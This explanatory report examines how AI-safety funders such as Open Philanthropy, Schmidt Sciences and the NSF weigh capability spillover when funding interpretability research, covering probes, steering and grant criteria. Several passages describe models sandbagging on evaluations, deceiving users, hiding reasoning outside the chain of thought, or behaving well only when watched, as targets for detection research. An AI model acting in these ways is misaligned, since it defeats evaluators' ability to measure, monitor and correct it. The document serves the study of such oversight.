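# How Philanthropic Funders Weigh Capability Spillover in Interpretability Grants

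## Interpretability grants and the problem of capability spillover

Interpretability is research that explains or uses what happens inside a trained AI model. A language model produces text by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, through many layers of computation. The model's weights, a much larger set of numbers learned in training, determine what each layer does to the activations. Anyone with full access to the model can read these numbers, but working out what they mean is hard. Philanthropic funders pay for that work because they expect it to help people detect and correct dangerous behaviour in AI systems.

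Knowledge gained from interpretability research can also help developers build stronger models. Capability spillover, which some authors call a capability externality, is progress in what AI systems can do that results from research meant to make them safer. A funder that wants to guard against spillover needs a screen, meaning any rule, question or review step that could lead the funder to reject or change a proposal because of its likely spillover.

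### One proposal, two uses

Suppose a university group asks for $600,000 over two years to build a lie detector for language models. The request would fit the 2026 interpretability call in which Schmidt Sciences, a science philanthropy, invited methods for detecting when a model's output contradicts what the model internally represents as true. The group would feed the model a few thousand statements already known to be true or false, record the activations for each, and use them to train a probe, a small classifier that detects a property such as falsehood from activations. In its simplest form, the probe computes p = σ(w·x + b), where x is the list of activations, training sets the numbers w and b, and σ converts the result into p, the probability that the statement is false.

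A safety team could run the probe alongside a deployed model and raise an alarm whenever p is high. A team trying to raise performance could have the model draft twenty answers to each question in a medical test, score them with the same w and b, and submit the one with the lowest p. If the probe works at all well on such questions, the score rises without retraining. Schmidt Sciences excludes work on reasoning accuracy unless the applicant ties it to deception, but this proposal is entirely about deception and would still give the performance team its method.

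Steering, which changes a model's behaviour by intervening on its activations or weights, can also serve both safety and capability. A common version replaces an activation x with x + αv, where v is a direction in activation space that researchers have linked to truthful answers and α sets the size of the change. Schmidt Sciences wants researchers to remove deceptive behaviours, including claims made with a misleading level of confidence. Removing that fault makes a model safer and also improves it as a product.

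Probes and steering both need someone to find the right direction. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for many directions at once by splitting activations into many rarely active features. It turns the activations x into a longer list f, then tries to rebuild x from f, producing x̂. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of f to zero. Because each feature then responds to few inputs, a person can often name it. A safety team might look for features that accompany deception, while a product team might look for features that accompany coding errors and adjust the training data.

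Interpretability methods are white-box techniques, which need access to a model's internals, while black-box techniques use only its inputs and outputs. According to Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), researchers had found few instances in which interpretability methods outperform black-box ones. This is a reason to think spillover has been small so far, since a team trying to improve performance gains little from a method that works less well than ordinary prompting or finetuning. But funders are paying to change this. Open Philanthropy listed practical applications of white-box techniques among its favourite topics, and Schmidt Sciences asks for tools that outperform baselines lacking access to a model's weights. If the grants produce such methods, spillover becomes more likely.

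A funder can aim for differential progress, which means advancing safety more than capabilities. Requiring zero spillover would rule out much useful AI research. Under the differential standard, a grant that helps developers a little may still be worth making if it helps safety much more, or if developers would soon have found the same technique without it. The standard is difficult to apply because someone has to estimate both effects before the research begins, and safety and capability have no common unit.

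### How spillover reaches developers

Interpretability research can contribute to capabilities most directly by suggesting a better architecture or training method. For example, a researcher who works out which parts of a model carry information across a long text, and which contribute little, also gives designers a hint about what to strengthen and what to leave out. Such a hint can fit in a paragraph, and the funder cannot take it back after publication. Reviewers will also struggle to foresee it, because the applicant does not yet know what the research will find.

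Spillover from tools is easier to foresee. Software that shows engineers why a model fails can speed up all model development, whatever the user's purpose. In *Why self-fund your regranting*, the funding platform Manifund traces Neuronpedia, a website for examining the features inside models, from a $2,500 proposal to infrastructure that DeepMind and Anthropic use. Both companies employ safety researchers and train frontier models, so their use of Neuronpedia does not by itself show whether it has caused any spillover.

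Interpretability grants also train researchers in skills that capability teams would pay for, and those researchers may later join such a team. People also move the other way. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking encourages staff at frontier AI companies to leave and start safety projects. A funder could ask applicants about their career plans, but the answers would not be binding.

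Prestige is the least tangible route for spillover. A developer that publishes admired safety research, or works with respected outside researchers whom a philanthropy supports, may find it easier to recruit staff, raise money and reassure regulators, all of which help it build stronger models. The same prestige may also give the developer's safety team more influence over its decisions, so whether the net effect is good or bad is open to dispute.

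### The funders

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025 it became Coefficient Giving, a name it thought better suited to a funder and adviser working with many donors (*The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). Its earlier documents carry the old name. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Interpretability accounts for only part of these totals. The 2025 call for technical research anticipated grants of $50,000 to $5 million, but the largest awards are now far bigger, including $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation that Geoffrey Irving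 leads.

The Long-Term Future Fund made much smaller grants. EA Funds, which housed it, reports more than 820 grants since 2017 worth just under $35 million, or roughly $42,000 each. ARM Fund's *Grants*, a page from a related fund with some of the same managers, lists $195,000 to start Leap Laboratories, an interpretability research organisation, and $52,000 for Arthur Conmy to spend six months on interpretability with the researcher Neel Nanda. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026. According to *Closing the LTFF* (2026), its managers are directing up to three-quarters of the remaining balance, mainly through a joint funding round called Lightcone Commons. The rest goes to start a successor with a new team, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, which typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 and accepts applications at any time.

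Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt founded Schmidt Sciences, which funds research from astrophysics to climate. It began funding AI safety with a $10 million programme for 27 projects, announced in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). Its 2026 interpretability call is a pilot with grants of $300,000 to $1 million, and good results may lead to a much larger investment. Schmidt Sciences (2026) also opened a broader call on trustworthy AI, with an upper tier of $1 million to $5 million or more. Both calls closed in May, with decisions due that summer. In the autumn, the news list on the Schmidt Sciences home page included several other awards but none for interpretability.

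Regranting platforms let individuals choose which projects to fund. Manifund gives each of its regrantors, mostly people with experience in AI safety, a budget to spend on projects they judge promising. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million in total and about $15,000 on average. The platform spent $2.0 million in its 2025 cycle and is now raising money for the next one. Its small grants can still have large consequences. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) cites the $143,000 with which four people started the research group Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant.

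Applicants can approach several of these funders, and the funders share projects with one another. Lightcone Commons, for example, has imported most of the Long-Term Future Fund's applications, and Moskovitz is one of its participating donors. A funder that turns down a project because of spillover therefore stops it only if the others also refuse it.

### From call to published record

An application often starts from a call for proposals, in which a funder sets out its topics and criteria. The funder can screen projects there with a scope rule, which excludes certain kinds of project whatever their quality. Anyone can read a call, so outsiders can see this stage of screening best. Some grants bypass calls, however. Coefficient Giving now helps create organisations it thinks should exist, and regrantors can back people they already know.

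Applicants in Open Philanthropy's 2025 process next submitted a 300-word expression of interest, which staff aimed to answer within two weeks. That is enough space to describe a method and a purpose, but a reader worried about spillover would probably have to infer the risk from the method. Staff could accept, decline, or tell the applicant to revise and resubmit. The last option would let them steer a project away from a troubling component without refusing it. Outsiders can see the submissions and replies only if an applicant shares them.

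Applicants who passed sent research plans, a timeline, a budget and details of their organisation. A short video call was usually enough to complete the investigation of a small grant, but for a larger one staff wanted to discuss their main concerns further. Open Philanthropy also warned that it might ask applicants to connect their work to its motivations, in effect by giving a theory of impact that set out the steps by which the research should reduce risk. This is the natural place to ask who else could use the result. At this stage, Schmidt Sciences uses external reviewers alongside its staff and publishes the criteria they apply. Outsiders can therefore see what reviewers must consider, but not what else they may raise in private.

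Unwritten considerations affect grants. *Closing the LTFF*, by the fund's outgoing manager, describes gradually adapting the range of grants under consideration to the legal and operational limits of the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. That filter concerned legal and reputational risk rather than capabilities, but concern about spillover could work the same way and be just as hard to see from outside.

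The decision may rest with a committee or with very few people. In the round that EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) covers, Long-Term Future Fund managers scored applications and voted, and Evan Hubinger stayed out of the vote on a researcher he was mentoring. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the main investigator. The funder approved $10 million for an institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. A short process can still include a question about spillover, but when two people decide, that depends heavily on whether either of them thinks to ask. A funder could also attach conditions at this point, such as a delay before publication, but outsiders would learn of them only if the funder or the grantee disclosed them.

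After awarding a grant, a funder may publish a write-up, which can run from one line in a database to several pages of reasoning. The ARM Fund's entries for interpretability grants are single lines. The Long-Term Future Fund's 2021 write-ups were much fuller and included the managers' doubts, but EA Funds showed them to grantees before publication. It also referred two grant requests, totaling $120,000, to private funders, and explained that it could do this when public reporting was an obstacle. Its successor fund plans quarterly reports and will leave some sensitive grants out of its database, counting them only in totals. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 overview of the field, had to estimate Coefficient Giving's spending from public grants, without a total for the non-public ones.

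Even a complete grants database would omit the proposals a funder turned down. If a funder rejected every interpretability project with serious spillover without saying why, its public list of grants could look much like that of a funder that had never considered spillover.

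## Open Philanthropy's calls for interpretability proposals

Open Philanthropy invited interpretability proposals in two large public calls, in 2021 and 2025. Neither call has a criterion on capability spillover, though both have other criteria that could exclude some high-spillover projects. However, the 2025 call also invites work that could directly improve a model's performance.

### The 2021 call

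In October 2021 Open Philanthropy published *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, which offered up to $1 million over two years for work on deep learning systems. Alignment is the problem of building AI systems that are more capable than their designers but still try to do what the designers intended. Interpretability was one of four research directions, alongside measuring risks, improving human feedback, and making AI systems truthful and honest. Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead ran the call, and Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, wrote the detailed section on interpretability. Bergal and Beckstead posted his text as *Interpretability* (2021) on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers.

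Olah wanted researchers to translate trained neural networks into algorithms that people can read. He argued that testing catches only the safety problems someone has thought to test for. Software engineers catch others by reading the code, and he hoped auditors could do the same with a network's weights. A project had to map weights to understandable algorithms, work on standard and widely used networks, and be able to find computations nobody expected. Its method also needed a plausible path to explaining a whole network without the human effort becoming unmanageable as models grew. Olah preferred a rigorous account of one small part of a model to a looser account of all of it.

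Some of these conditions favour research that developers could use. A method that works on standard networks and scales to large ones should also work on commercial models. Olah was especially interested in features that appear only in large models and seem linked to new kinds of capability. He also asked what happens inside a network at the size where it suddenly becomes able to do a task such as arithmetic. Safety researchers want to know because a model that suddenly gains an ability can also suddenly become dangerous. Developers might use the same findings to produce the ability sooner or in a smaller model.

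Symmetry is another example. In image networks, many neurons are copies of one detector turned to different angles. According to Olah, accounting for such symmetries can make a circuit (a group of connected neurons that performs some function) up to 50 times simpler. He wanted to know whether language models have comparable structure. If they do, designers might save computation by building that structure in from the start. Neither Olah's text nor the main call mentions this possibility or any other kind of capability spillover.

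Applicants had to explain in two to five pages their planned steps, the result they hoped for, and how that result would help avoid particular alignment failures or otherwise reduce the chance of AI systems taking control from humanity. Open Philanthropy promised to examine these explanations critically. A reviewer might have raised spillover, but applicants only had to describe benefits. Grantees also had to send a three-page progress report every six months. Staff could have used these reports to spot results with capability uses, although the call contained no instruction to report them.

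Open Philanthropy's earlier draft of the call included a draft application form with fields for a CV, collaborators, research direction, project description, budget, duration and references, plus an optional box for anything else. None of the fields concerned capability spillover.

In the draft, Open Philanthropy also expressed interest in research that makes it "comparatively easier" to create powerful systems with trustworthy objectives. The final version says only "easier". Suppose a trustworthy system costs $12 billion to build and an untrustworthy one costs $10 billion. Research that cuts both costs by $2 billion makes the trustworthy system easier to build but leaves the gap between them unchanged, so it fits only the final wording. The change may have been only stylistic. In both versions, Open Philanthropy worries that people will deploy untrustworthy systems if those are cheaper,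 which is close to the idea of differential progress, but it did not turn that worry into a test for individual proposals.

Before launching the call, Open Philanthropy asked forum readers for feedback on the draft. In the short public thread, people discussed topics such as the deadline and whether the call would cover systems other than deep learning, but nobody mentioned spillover. Readers could also comment in the draft itself.

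*Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a longer public reply from November 2021, strongly supported Olah's approach. Its author thought interpretability could give early warning that a model was behaving well only because people were watching. The reply also proposes that researchers test their understanding of a network by replacing a piece of it with an algorithm they wrote themselves, then checking that the network still performs as well. In an existing experiment of this kind, deleting a set of curve-detecting neurons reduced an image network's accuracy by 3.3%, and a hand-written replacement recovered about half of the loss. The author hoped that researchers who did not have to copy the original architecture could exceed the original accuracy. By that standard, the best proof of understanding a model would be to improve it, but the reply does not discuss this capability spillover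 as a risk.

### The 2025 call

In 2025 Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months, with substantially more available if it received enough good applications. The accompanying guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), covers 21 areas of technical AI safety research. For most areas, it lists eligibility criteria that proposals must meet and "nice-to-have" criteria that count in their favour. Staff starred their favourite areas and set a high bar for three others. They acknowledged that the list leaned towards subjects their evaluators knew.

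Seven of the areas come under the heading of model transparency. Several terms in their criteria need explaining:

- A baseline is the existing method against which researchers measure a new one.
- Sparse dictionary learning is the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders.
- A toy model is a deliberately simple network that researchers study in place of a large one.
- A forward pass is one run through all of a model's layers, which produces one token, meaning a word or part of a word.
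- A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer.
- Pythia-70m is a small public language model with about 70 million weights.

| Area | Eligibility criteria | Nice-to-have criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques (starred) | Compare the strongest available white-box and black-box methods | Turn the measurements into reproducible benchmarks; investigate why current techniques fail |
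| Activation monitoring | Compare with strong baselines; use probes for monitoring, not steering | Detect properties of outputs; generalise well to new situations; detect falsehoods; test probes trained on text the model did not itself produce |
| Finding feature representations | State which weakness of sparse dictionary learning the project tackles | Depart substantially from existing techniques; use standard benchmarks; check that a probe has not found a feature the model does not represent |
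| Toy models for interpretability | Name the unexplained phenomenon and why it matters, or choose a toy model that is both informative and feasible to reverse engineer | Connect the findings to large language models |
| Externalizing reasoning | Make a model very weak in one forward pass but much stronger with a long chain of thought; go beyond what companies already have reason to do; keep the reasoning in natural language; give a clear budget | None |
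| Interpretability benchmarks | None | For networks built to run a known algorithm, make both the internal structure and the algorithm realistic |
| More transparent architectures (high bar) | Eventually build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m; give a clear budget; test whether the model is more interpretable | Analyse how much harder it is to reach frontier capabilities with the new design |

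Neither the guide nor the main page, including its FAQ, has a criterion on capability spillover for these seven areas or the other 14. Neither requires applicants to estimate spillover or excludes projects that have too much of it. The main page describes what applicants had to send at each stage but doesn't reproduce the application form's questions, so this finding covers only the published criteria.

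Some restrictions elsewhere in the guide do exclude capability work, though for other reasons. In the area on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules, Open Philanthropy wanted proposals about models competently pursuing bad goals and excluded simple mistakes and made-up facts. Staff expected simple mistakes to become rarer anyway as developers made models more capable. A project that only reduced such mistakes would be ineligible in this area, even though a developer might value it highly. In another area, on how models make decisions, staff excluded studies of how models learn new skills or understand language.

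These restrictions do not extend to interpretability. Under the heading of toy models, Open Philanthropy invited research on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, and suggested that ambitious versions of this work could improve understanding of learning in general. In a separate area on theory, outside model transparency, staff wanted to know why neural networks work so much better than existing theory guarantees. They conceded that some of these questions were not directly related to risks from powerful AI, but thought the answers might help predict how models behave in unfamiliar situations. A good theory of why networks learn well could also help developers train better networks.

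### Capability elicitation

The starred area on white-box applications includes steering, finding inputs that cause bad behaviour, removing dangerous knowledge, and capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Open Philanthropy wanted better elicitation for capability evaluations. It was particularly concerned about sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability during a test. But staff added that strong versions of this work could serve as "transparent, understandable post-training capability augmentation". Their example was finding and removing the parts of a model's weights that are noise, which earlier research had found can improve performance.

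The safety case for elicitation is straightforward. Suppose a developer will hold back any model that correctly answers more than half of a set of questions about making biological weapons. Testers using ordinary prompts get a score of 35%, so the developer releases the model. If a patient user can get 60%, the test has failed. Let M be the score that testers obtain and C the best score anyone could obtain from the same weights. The evaluation understates the danger by C − M, and better elicitation narrows that gap by raising M.

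Other parts of the call support this safety reading. Open Philanthropy had a separate call for improving capability evaluations. In the research area on whether models can hide dangerous behaviour, it also proposed experiments with password-locked models, which are trained to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Researchers would look for tasks on which the model's full performance is hard to restore. If testers cannot recover an ability that researchers deliberately hid, they have little reason to trust a low score from a model that might be hiding one on its own.

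The passage also supports a less comfortable reading, that the call funds performance gains. Removing noise changes the model's weights, so the improvement lasts after the evaluation ends, and whoever discovers the change can pass it to the team that runs the product. Staff attached no warning to the sentence about augmentation, and the words "transparent" and "understandable" suggest that they saw some merit in it. They may have thought it safer to improve a model through a change people understand than through more training whose effects nobody can follow.

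A technique's capability spillover depends largely on whether it recovers an ability or adds one. If a model underperforms only when it detects a test, ordinary users already get its full performance, so a method that defeats sandbagging gives the developer a more accurate measurement but little extra capability. Removing noise, however, could give the developer performance that no user had before. Testers still have a reason to study noise removal, because someone who stole the weights or downloaded published ones could make the same edit. A cautious estimate of C should include what that person could achieve.

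Both readings can therefore describe the same experiment, and the spillover depends largely on who gets the method afterwards. A funder could support the evaluation while limiting the augmentation, for instance by having grantees publish their scores and share the method only with testers. The guide does not require this, nor does it require white-box projects to stay within evaluations, since the area's only eligibility criterion is comparison with strong baselines. The text indicates that Open Philanthropy wanted elicitation mainly for evaluation and considered performance gains acceptable and perhaps welcome. It did not expect quick success, however, because staff thought current interpretability techniques were too inaccurate to achieve many of the area's goals.

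### Reasoning beyond the commercial frontier

A language model does some of its reasoning inside the forward pass, where people cannot easily follow it, and some in its chain of thought, which they can read. Open Philanthropy asked for methods for moving more of this reasoning into text. Much smaller models that depended on written reasoning would have less room for undetectable plans. A developer could then watch for signs of deception by reading the text, provided it faithfully reflected the model's reasoning.

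Companies were already building models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek's r1. One eligibility criterion, headed "Beyond the commercial frontier", therefore required proposals to push further towards written reasoning than commercial researchers had an incentive to go. Applicants could compare their method with one that relied heavily on long reasoning, or do basic research on less capable models. They also had to aim for a larger gap between a model's performance with and without a chain of thought than existing techniques produce.

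This criterion is the closest of any in the seven areas to a test of what would happen without the grant. It helps the funder avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway, but it does little to prevent spillover, because the work it screens out would add little to capabilities. A grantee who goes beyond what companies are about to do may still find a way to improve performance that those companies would not otherwise have had.

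The required gap also fails to separate safety from capability. It is a model's score with a chain of thought minus its score without one. If a model scores 70 with a chain of thought and 40 without, the gap is 30, and a researcher could satisfy the criterion by widening it to 50 in two ways. Lowering the score without a chain of thought to 20 would make hidden reasoning harder without improving the product. Raising the score with a chain of thought to 90 would produce a far stronger model.

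Two of the suggested projects differ a lot in their likely spillover. In one, a frontier model would write out reasoning before the hard-to-predict tokens in a training set, and an extremely small model would then learn from the expanded text. A company could train a larger model on the same text. In the other, researchers would modify or filter the training data so that a model could not reason about scheming against its developers without writing the reasoning down. This has no obvious use for improving general performance. Both projects fit the area, and a reviewer following only the published criteria would have no reason to prefer the second because of spillover.

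### The high bar for new architectures

Researchers can also design models to be easier to understand from the start. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for such proposals and encouraged applicants who were considering more than one area to choose another. Staff thought the topic had been more intellectually appealing than tractable, and they worried that they might lack the expertise to recognise useful proposals. They did not cite capability spillover as a reason, although better architectures are an obvious route to stronger models.

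Open Philanthropy attached almost the same warning to conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI, which is much less likely to improve a model's performance. It is therefore doubtful that the warning about architectures was a discreet way of limiting spillover. The high bar may still have reduced spillover by keeping the number of grants down, but it would not have distinguished designs that help developers a lot from designs that hardly help them.

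The other criteria in this area tend to favor designs that perform well. Staff did not insist that new architectures compete with standard ones, and they saw value in studying simple, transparent models. But one reason they gave for keeping an architecture close to existing language models was that it would be more likely to become competitive. Open Philanthropy also warned that large projects might have to meet the criteria for new approaches to aligning superintelligence, which include a preference for designs that could compete on computing efficiency.

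This preference has a good safety rationale. Alignment researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance or money a developer gives up by choosing a safer method. A company is unlikely to adopt a transparent architecture if the tax is high. Olah similarly said in 2021 that a model specially designed to be interpretable could count as a milestone if it was as easy to train as an ordinary one and performed equally well.

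If the funder wants developers to adopt the result, it cannot treat usefulness to developers as a flaw in a proposal. A workable screen would have to distinguish reducing the tax from improving on the best existing models. The capability analysis that staff hoped to see in this area could provide the numbers needed to do so. For example, a transparent design that needs 5% more computation than the best existing models to reach a given score carries a small tax, while one that needs 20% less is a capability advance. The guide has no rule for proposals that seem likely to produce the second kind of design.

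### Criteria that could filter spillover indirectly

Some ordinary quality criteria might screen out projects with high spillover, although Open Philanthropy did not write them for that purpose. The most prominent is the demand for strong black-box baselines, which requires researchers who want to steer a model through its activations to compare their results with methods such as prompting. The guide cites comparisons in which white-box methods failed to outperform black-box ones, including one where steering with sparse-autoencoder features reduced bias no better than careful prompting. Publishing such results probably reduces spillover, because developers learn that the technique offers them little.

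When the white-box method wins, the comparison shows developers how much better it is than the tools they already use. Because Open Philanthropy was looking for such successes, the baseline requirement is a poor screen for spillover. It tends to remove methods that few developers would have adopted and draw attention to the ones developers would adopt.

Requiring applicants to link their projects to threat models, meaning accounts of how AI could cause serious harm, would help screen out a different kind of proposal, one meant only to make models faster or more accurate. Its applicants would struggle to tie it to Open Philanthropy's 2025 motivations, which concerned near-human-level systems and superintelligence. A group proposing a lie detector could make the link easily and honestly, even if its probe had other uses. In 2021 every applicant had to explain the project's impact, but in 2025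 staff only reserved the right to ask for a link to threat models.

Open Philanthropy limited activation monitoring projects to probes that detect bad behaviour while a model is running, and placed steering under white-box applications. Under this rule, the funded project does not change the model's behaviour, but someone else could still use the finished probe to raise performance. Staff were especially interested in detecting falsehoods, and preferred probes that respond when a model is about to say something false over probes that judge statements in its input. The preferred probes are better suited to monitoring for deception, and also to choosing among a model's own drafts.

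Open Philanthropy (2025) also posted the guide on the AI Alignment Forum, where a related objection came up in a discussion of AI debate and other ways of overseeing models. One commenter suspected that companies would adopt such methods anyway if they improved capabilities, and would otherwise ignore them because the case for risk reduction was weak. The commenter, who later conceded being at least partly wrong, was concerned that safety funding might be wasted. Nobody in the thread raised spillover from interpretability. But if companies would adopt methods that improve capabilities anyway, funding those methods would also cause little spillover.

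### After the 2025 call

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published new criteria for interpretability since changing its name to Coefficient Giving. Its 2025 guide remains online with a note that some of the content may be outdated. Under the new name, it ran another call on a different subject, AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, which closed in February 2026.

Further technical calls may follow. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement with the funder's technical AI safety team, offered through a research training programme, in which a fellow might write a section of a future call. The fellow would work under a mentor, review the literature and collect the views of many outside experts. The fellow, the mentor or the experts could propose a criterion on spillover before the next call goes out.

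## Schmidt Sciences, the National Science Foundation and other calls that limit scope

Two years before its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy helped pay for a National Science Foundation (NSF) programme with a written rule against some kinds of capability work. The rule comes closer to a screen for capability spillover than anything in Open Philanthropy's own calls, although NSF did not name spillover as its reason. NSF, a US federal agency that funds university research, ran the programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited research on keeping systems that contain machine learning safe in conditions their designers did not expect. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years, in grants of up to $1.5 million, and Open Philanthropy gave $5 million.

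### The National Science Foundation's rule

NSF included interpretability in the scope of its call. It explained that safety may sometimes require new ways to reverse-engineer and interpret a trained model, because black-box tests alone would miss some unexpected behaviour. It excluded proposals in which the safety gain is "primarily" a by-product of better scores on performance measures unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on standard tasks.

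Suppose a project reduces collisions in a driving simulation from 100 to 60. The car avoids 30 of the 40 collisions because its image recognition is more accurate in general, and the other 10 because a new monitor stops it in unfamiliar surroundings. If "primarily" means more than half, the project is out of scope. It would be in scope if the monitor accounted for 30 and better recognition for 10.

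Both numbers count collisions, so a reviewer can compare them without a common unit for safety and capability. This makes the rule easier to apply than a general standard of differential progress, but the rule does not account for the size of the performance gain. The second version of the project would stay in scope even if the same research let developers train any image model at half the cost.

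NSF said that safety takes more than accuracy, efficiency and scale, since systems must also withstand extreme events and be monitored for unsafe behaviour. It did not describe better performance as a danger. A new $20 million programme gives university groups a reason to relabel ordinary machine learning research as safety research. The rule would help reviewers reject such proposals, which may have been its main purpose. Rejecting them would also reduce spillover, because they are mostly capability work.

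One phrase in the solicitation seems to conflict with the rule. In the sentence that allows interpretability work, NSF also sought "methods for improving the performance by directly adapting the systems' internal logic". Steering fits that description. If "performance" means safe performance, the request is consistent with the rule. If it includes ordinary accuracy, an applicant could propose to raise accuracy by editing a model's weights, but would have to show that most of the safety gain came from something other than the higher accuracy.

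Applicants had up to 15 pages to make their case, in a project description with four compulsory sections:

- Components described the parts of the system that use machine learning and why they suited it.
- Rationale explained in plain language what safety meant for the whole system and why it was critical.
- Safety Plan set out the conditions under which the system would be safe and a technique for measuring how far it met the definition.
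- Validation explained how the team would test its claims, through simulation, prototypes and work with real systems. Projects above $800,000 had to include an experiment on a real system.

NSF returned without review any proposal that lacked one of these sections. Applicants had to define and measure safety separately from accuracy, so a group with only an accuracy score would have struggled to complete the sections. But no section required applicants to say how the project would affect standard performance, and the programme's additional review criteria repeated the four sections without adding that question. Reviewers had to work out for themselves how much of the promised safety would come from a generally better system.

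NSF also applied the two criteria it uses for all proposals, intellectual merit and broader impacts. Its examples of broader impacts include greater US economic competitiveness and more partnerships with industry. If a proposal was in scope, a reviewer could therefore have counted its method's usefulness to AI companies in its favour.

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had no vote on the awards, but they could observe the review and read proposals, unattributed reviews and panel summaries. Open Philanthropy's staff could therefore see whether reviewers used the rule. Open Philanthropy had already co-sponsored this programme when it published its 2025 call without an equivalent rule. The organisation probably knew of the idea, though the people who wrote the 2025 call may not have worked on the NSF programme.

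In its first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects. It did not describe any of them as interpretability research in its published summaries. Several concern self-driving cars, robots or power systems. Two deal directly with generative AI. One, at Harvard, is about mathematical assurances that such systems will behave as intended. The other, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, is about checking and enforcing safety constraints as a model generates its output.

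The summaries are only one to three sentences long, so some of the projects may include interpretability work that they don't mention. The absence of interpretability from the summaries is also weak evidence about the rule, because few interpretability groups may have applied. Applicants had to define safety for a whole system and validate it rigorously, which is hard for a team that studies one part of a language model.

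One award also shows how much useful engineering the rule allows. Researchers at the University of Virginia proposed to generate rare but realistic scenarios that make self-driving software fail, then improve the software so that the failures do not recur. This would make the product better as well as safer, but the rule allows it because avoiding crashes is itself a measure of safety, and the rule concerns metrics unrelated to safety.

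### The Schmidt Sciences interpretability call

Schmidt Sciences limited its 2026 interpretability call by subject. Projects last one to three years and must deal with detecting or reducing deceptive behaviour in language models. Reviewers for Schmidt Sciences apply six criteria:

1. Fit with the research agenda
2. Scientific quality and rigour
3. Potential impact
4. Feasibility and scope
5. Team expertise
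6. Cost effectiveness

None of these mentions capability spillover. Under the potential impact criterion, reviewers ask whether a successful project would materially advance AI interpretability or meaningfully change how people understand, measure or manage risks. Applicants can therefore meet the criterion by showing that their project would advance interpretability, without arguing that the advance would reduce risk.

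Schmidt Sciences asks for tools that beat baselines that lack access to a model's weights, to prove that researchers can use what they learn about the model's internals. For steering, it is especially interested in methods that beat both prompting and ordinary finetuning, though it would also fund negative results showing that ordinary finetuning consistently works better. As a screen for spillover, this criterion has the same weakness as Open Philanthropy's baseline requirement.

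Schmidt Sciences' programme page, *AI Interpretability*, describes a more demanding test. Red teams would compete against blue teams, which would have to uncover deceptive behaviours they did not know about in advance. The outputs would include research papers, so the best detection methods would probably become public.

A scope rule at the end of the call comes closest to limiting spillover. Schmidt Sciences excludes eight kinds of interpretability work unless the project also explicitly assesses its effect on monitoring, steering or assessing deceptive behaviour:

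- forecasting how models generalise to new situations
- improving the accuracy or quality of a model's reasoning
- distilling knowledge from models, for example by training a small model to imitate a large one
- applying AI to science
- improving collaboration between people and AI through transparent reasoning
- general-purpose auditing techniques
- adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail
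- capability elicitation

Some of the excluded topics are obvious sources of spillover. Developers already pay for better reasoning and cheaper small models, and Open Philanthropy had invited work on capability elicitation the year before. But auditing, forecasting generalisation and adversarial robustness are mainstream safety subjects. A funder excluding topics because of spillover would be unlikely to list them with reasoning accuracy.

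Schmidt Sciences says it excludes these projects because they lack a clear application to studying deception, the programme's focus. It considers deception an ideal target for interpretability tools because frontier models are deceiving users more often. It also plans to support some related topics through its other 2026 call. Moving a topic to another budget would not reduce spillover, so this is further evidence that the rule has a different purpose.

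The rule is also easy to satisfy. A team with a new way of training small models to imitate large ones could add an experiment that measures whether the small model inherits the large one's deceptive behavior. The result would be worth knowing, and the project would have a good claim to be in scope, but developers would still get the improved training method.

Schmidt Sciences defines deceptive behaviour broadly enough to include many faults that companies want to remove from their products anyway, such as evasive answers, excessive agreeableness and false claims about what a model can do. In the call's section on applications, it asks whether new detection and steering techniques can "unlock use cases of AI". A project on this question is within the call's scope and, if it succeeded, would help developers sell their models.

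### The Science of Trustworthy AI call

In 2026, Schmidt Sciences opened a broader call on the science of trustworthy AI, with almost the same six criteria but a stricter version of potential impact. A project should materially advance the field, and reviewers also ask whether there is "a plausible argument" that it will meaningfully reduce risks from frontier AI.

A reviewer could use this question to raise spillover, since a project that makes models easier to oversee but also speeds up the development of dangerous ones may not reduce risk overall. But Schmidt Sciences does not ask applicants to weigh these effects against each other, and an applicant could make a plausible argument that lists only the benefits. It does warn that proposals are often uncompetitive because they don't clearly state what would happen if the project succeeded. For some projects, an honest statement would include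 faster capability progress.

Projects devoted entirely to interpretability do not face this stricter question. Schmidt Sciences' research agenda for the call, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), excludes them and directs them to the interpretability pilot, where advancing the field is enough. Only projects that combine interpretability with other work could face the question. For example, one topic in the agenda is when intervening on a model's internal features works better than further training on its behaviour.

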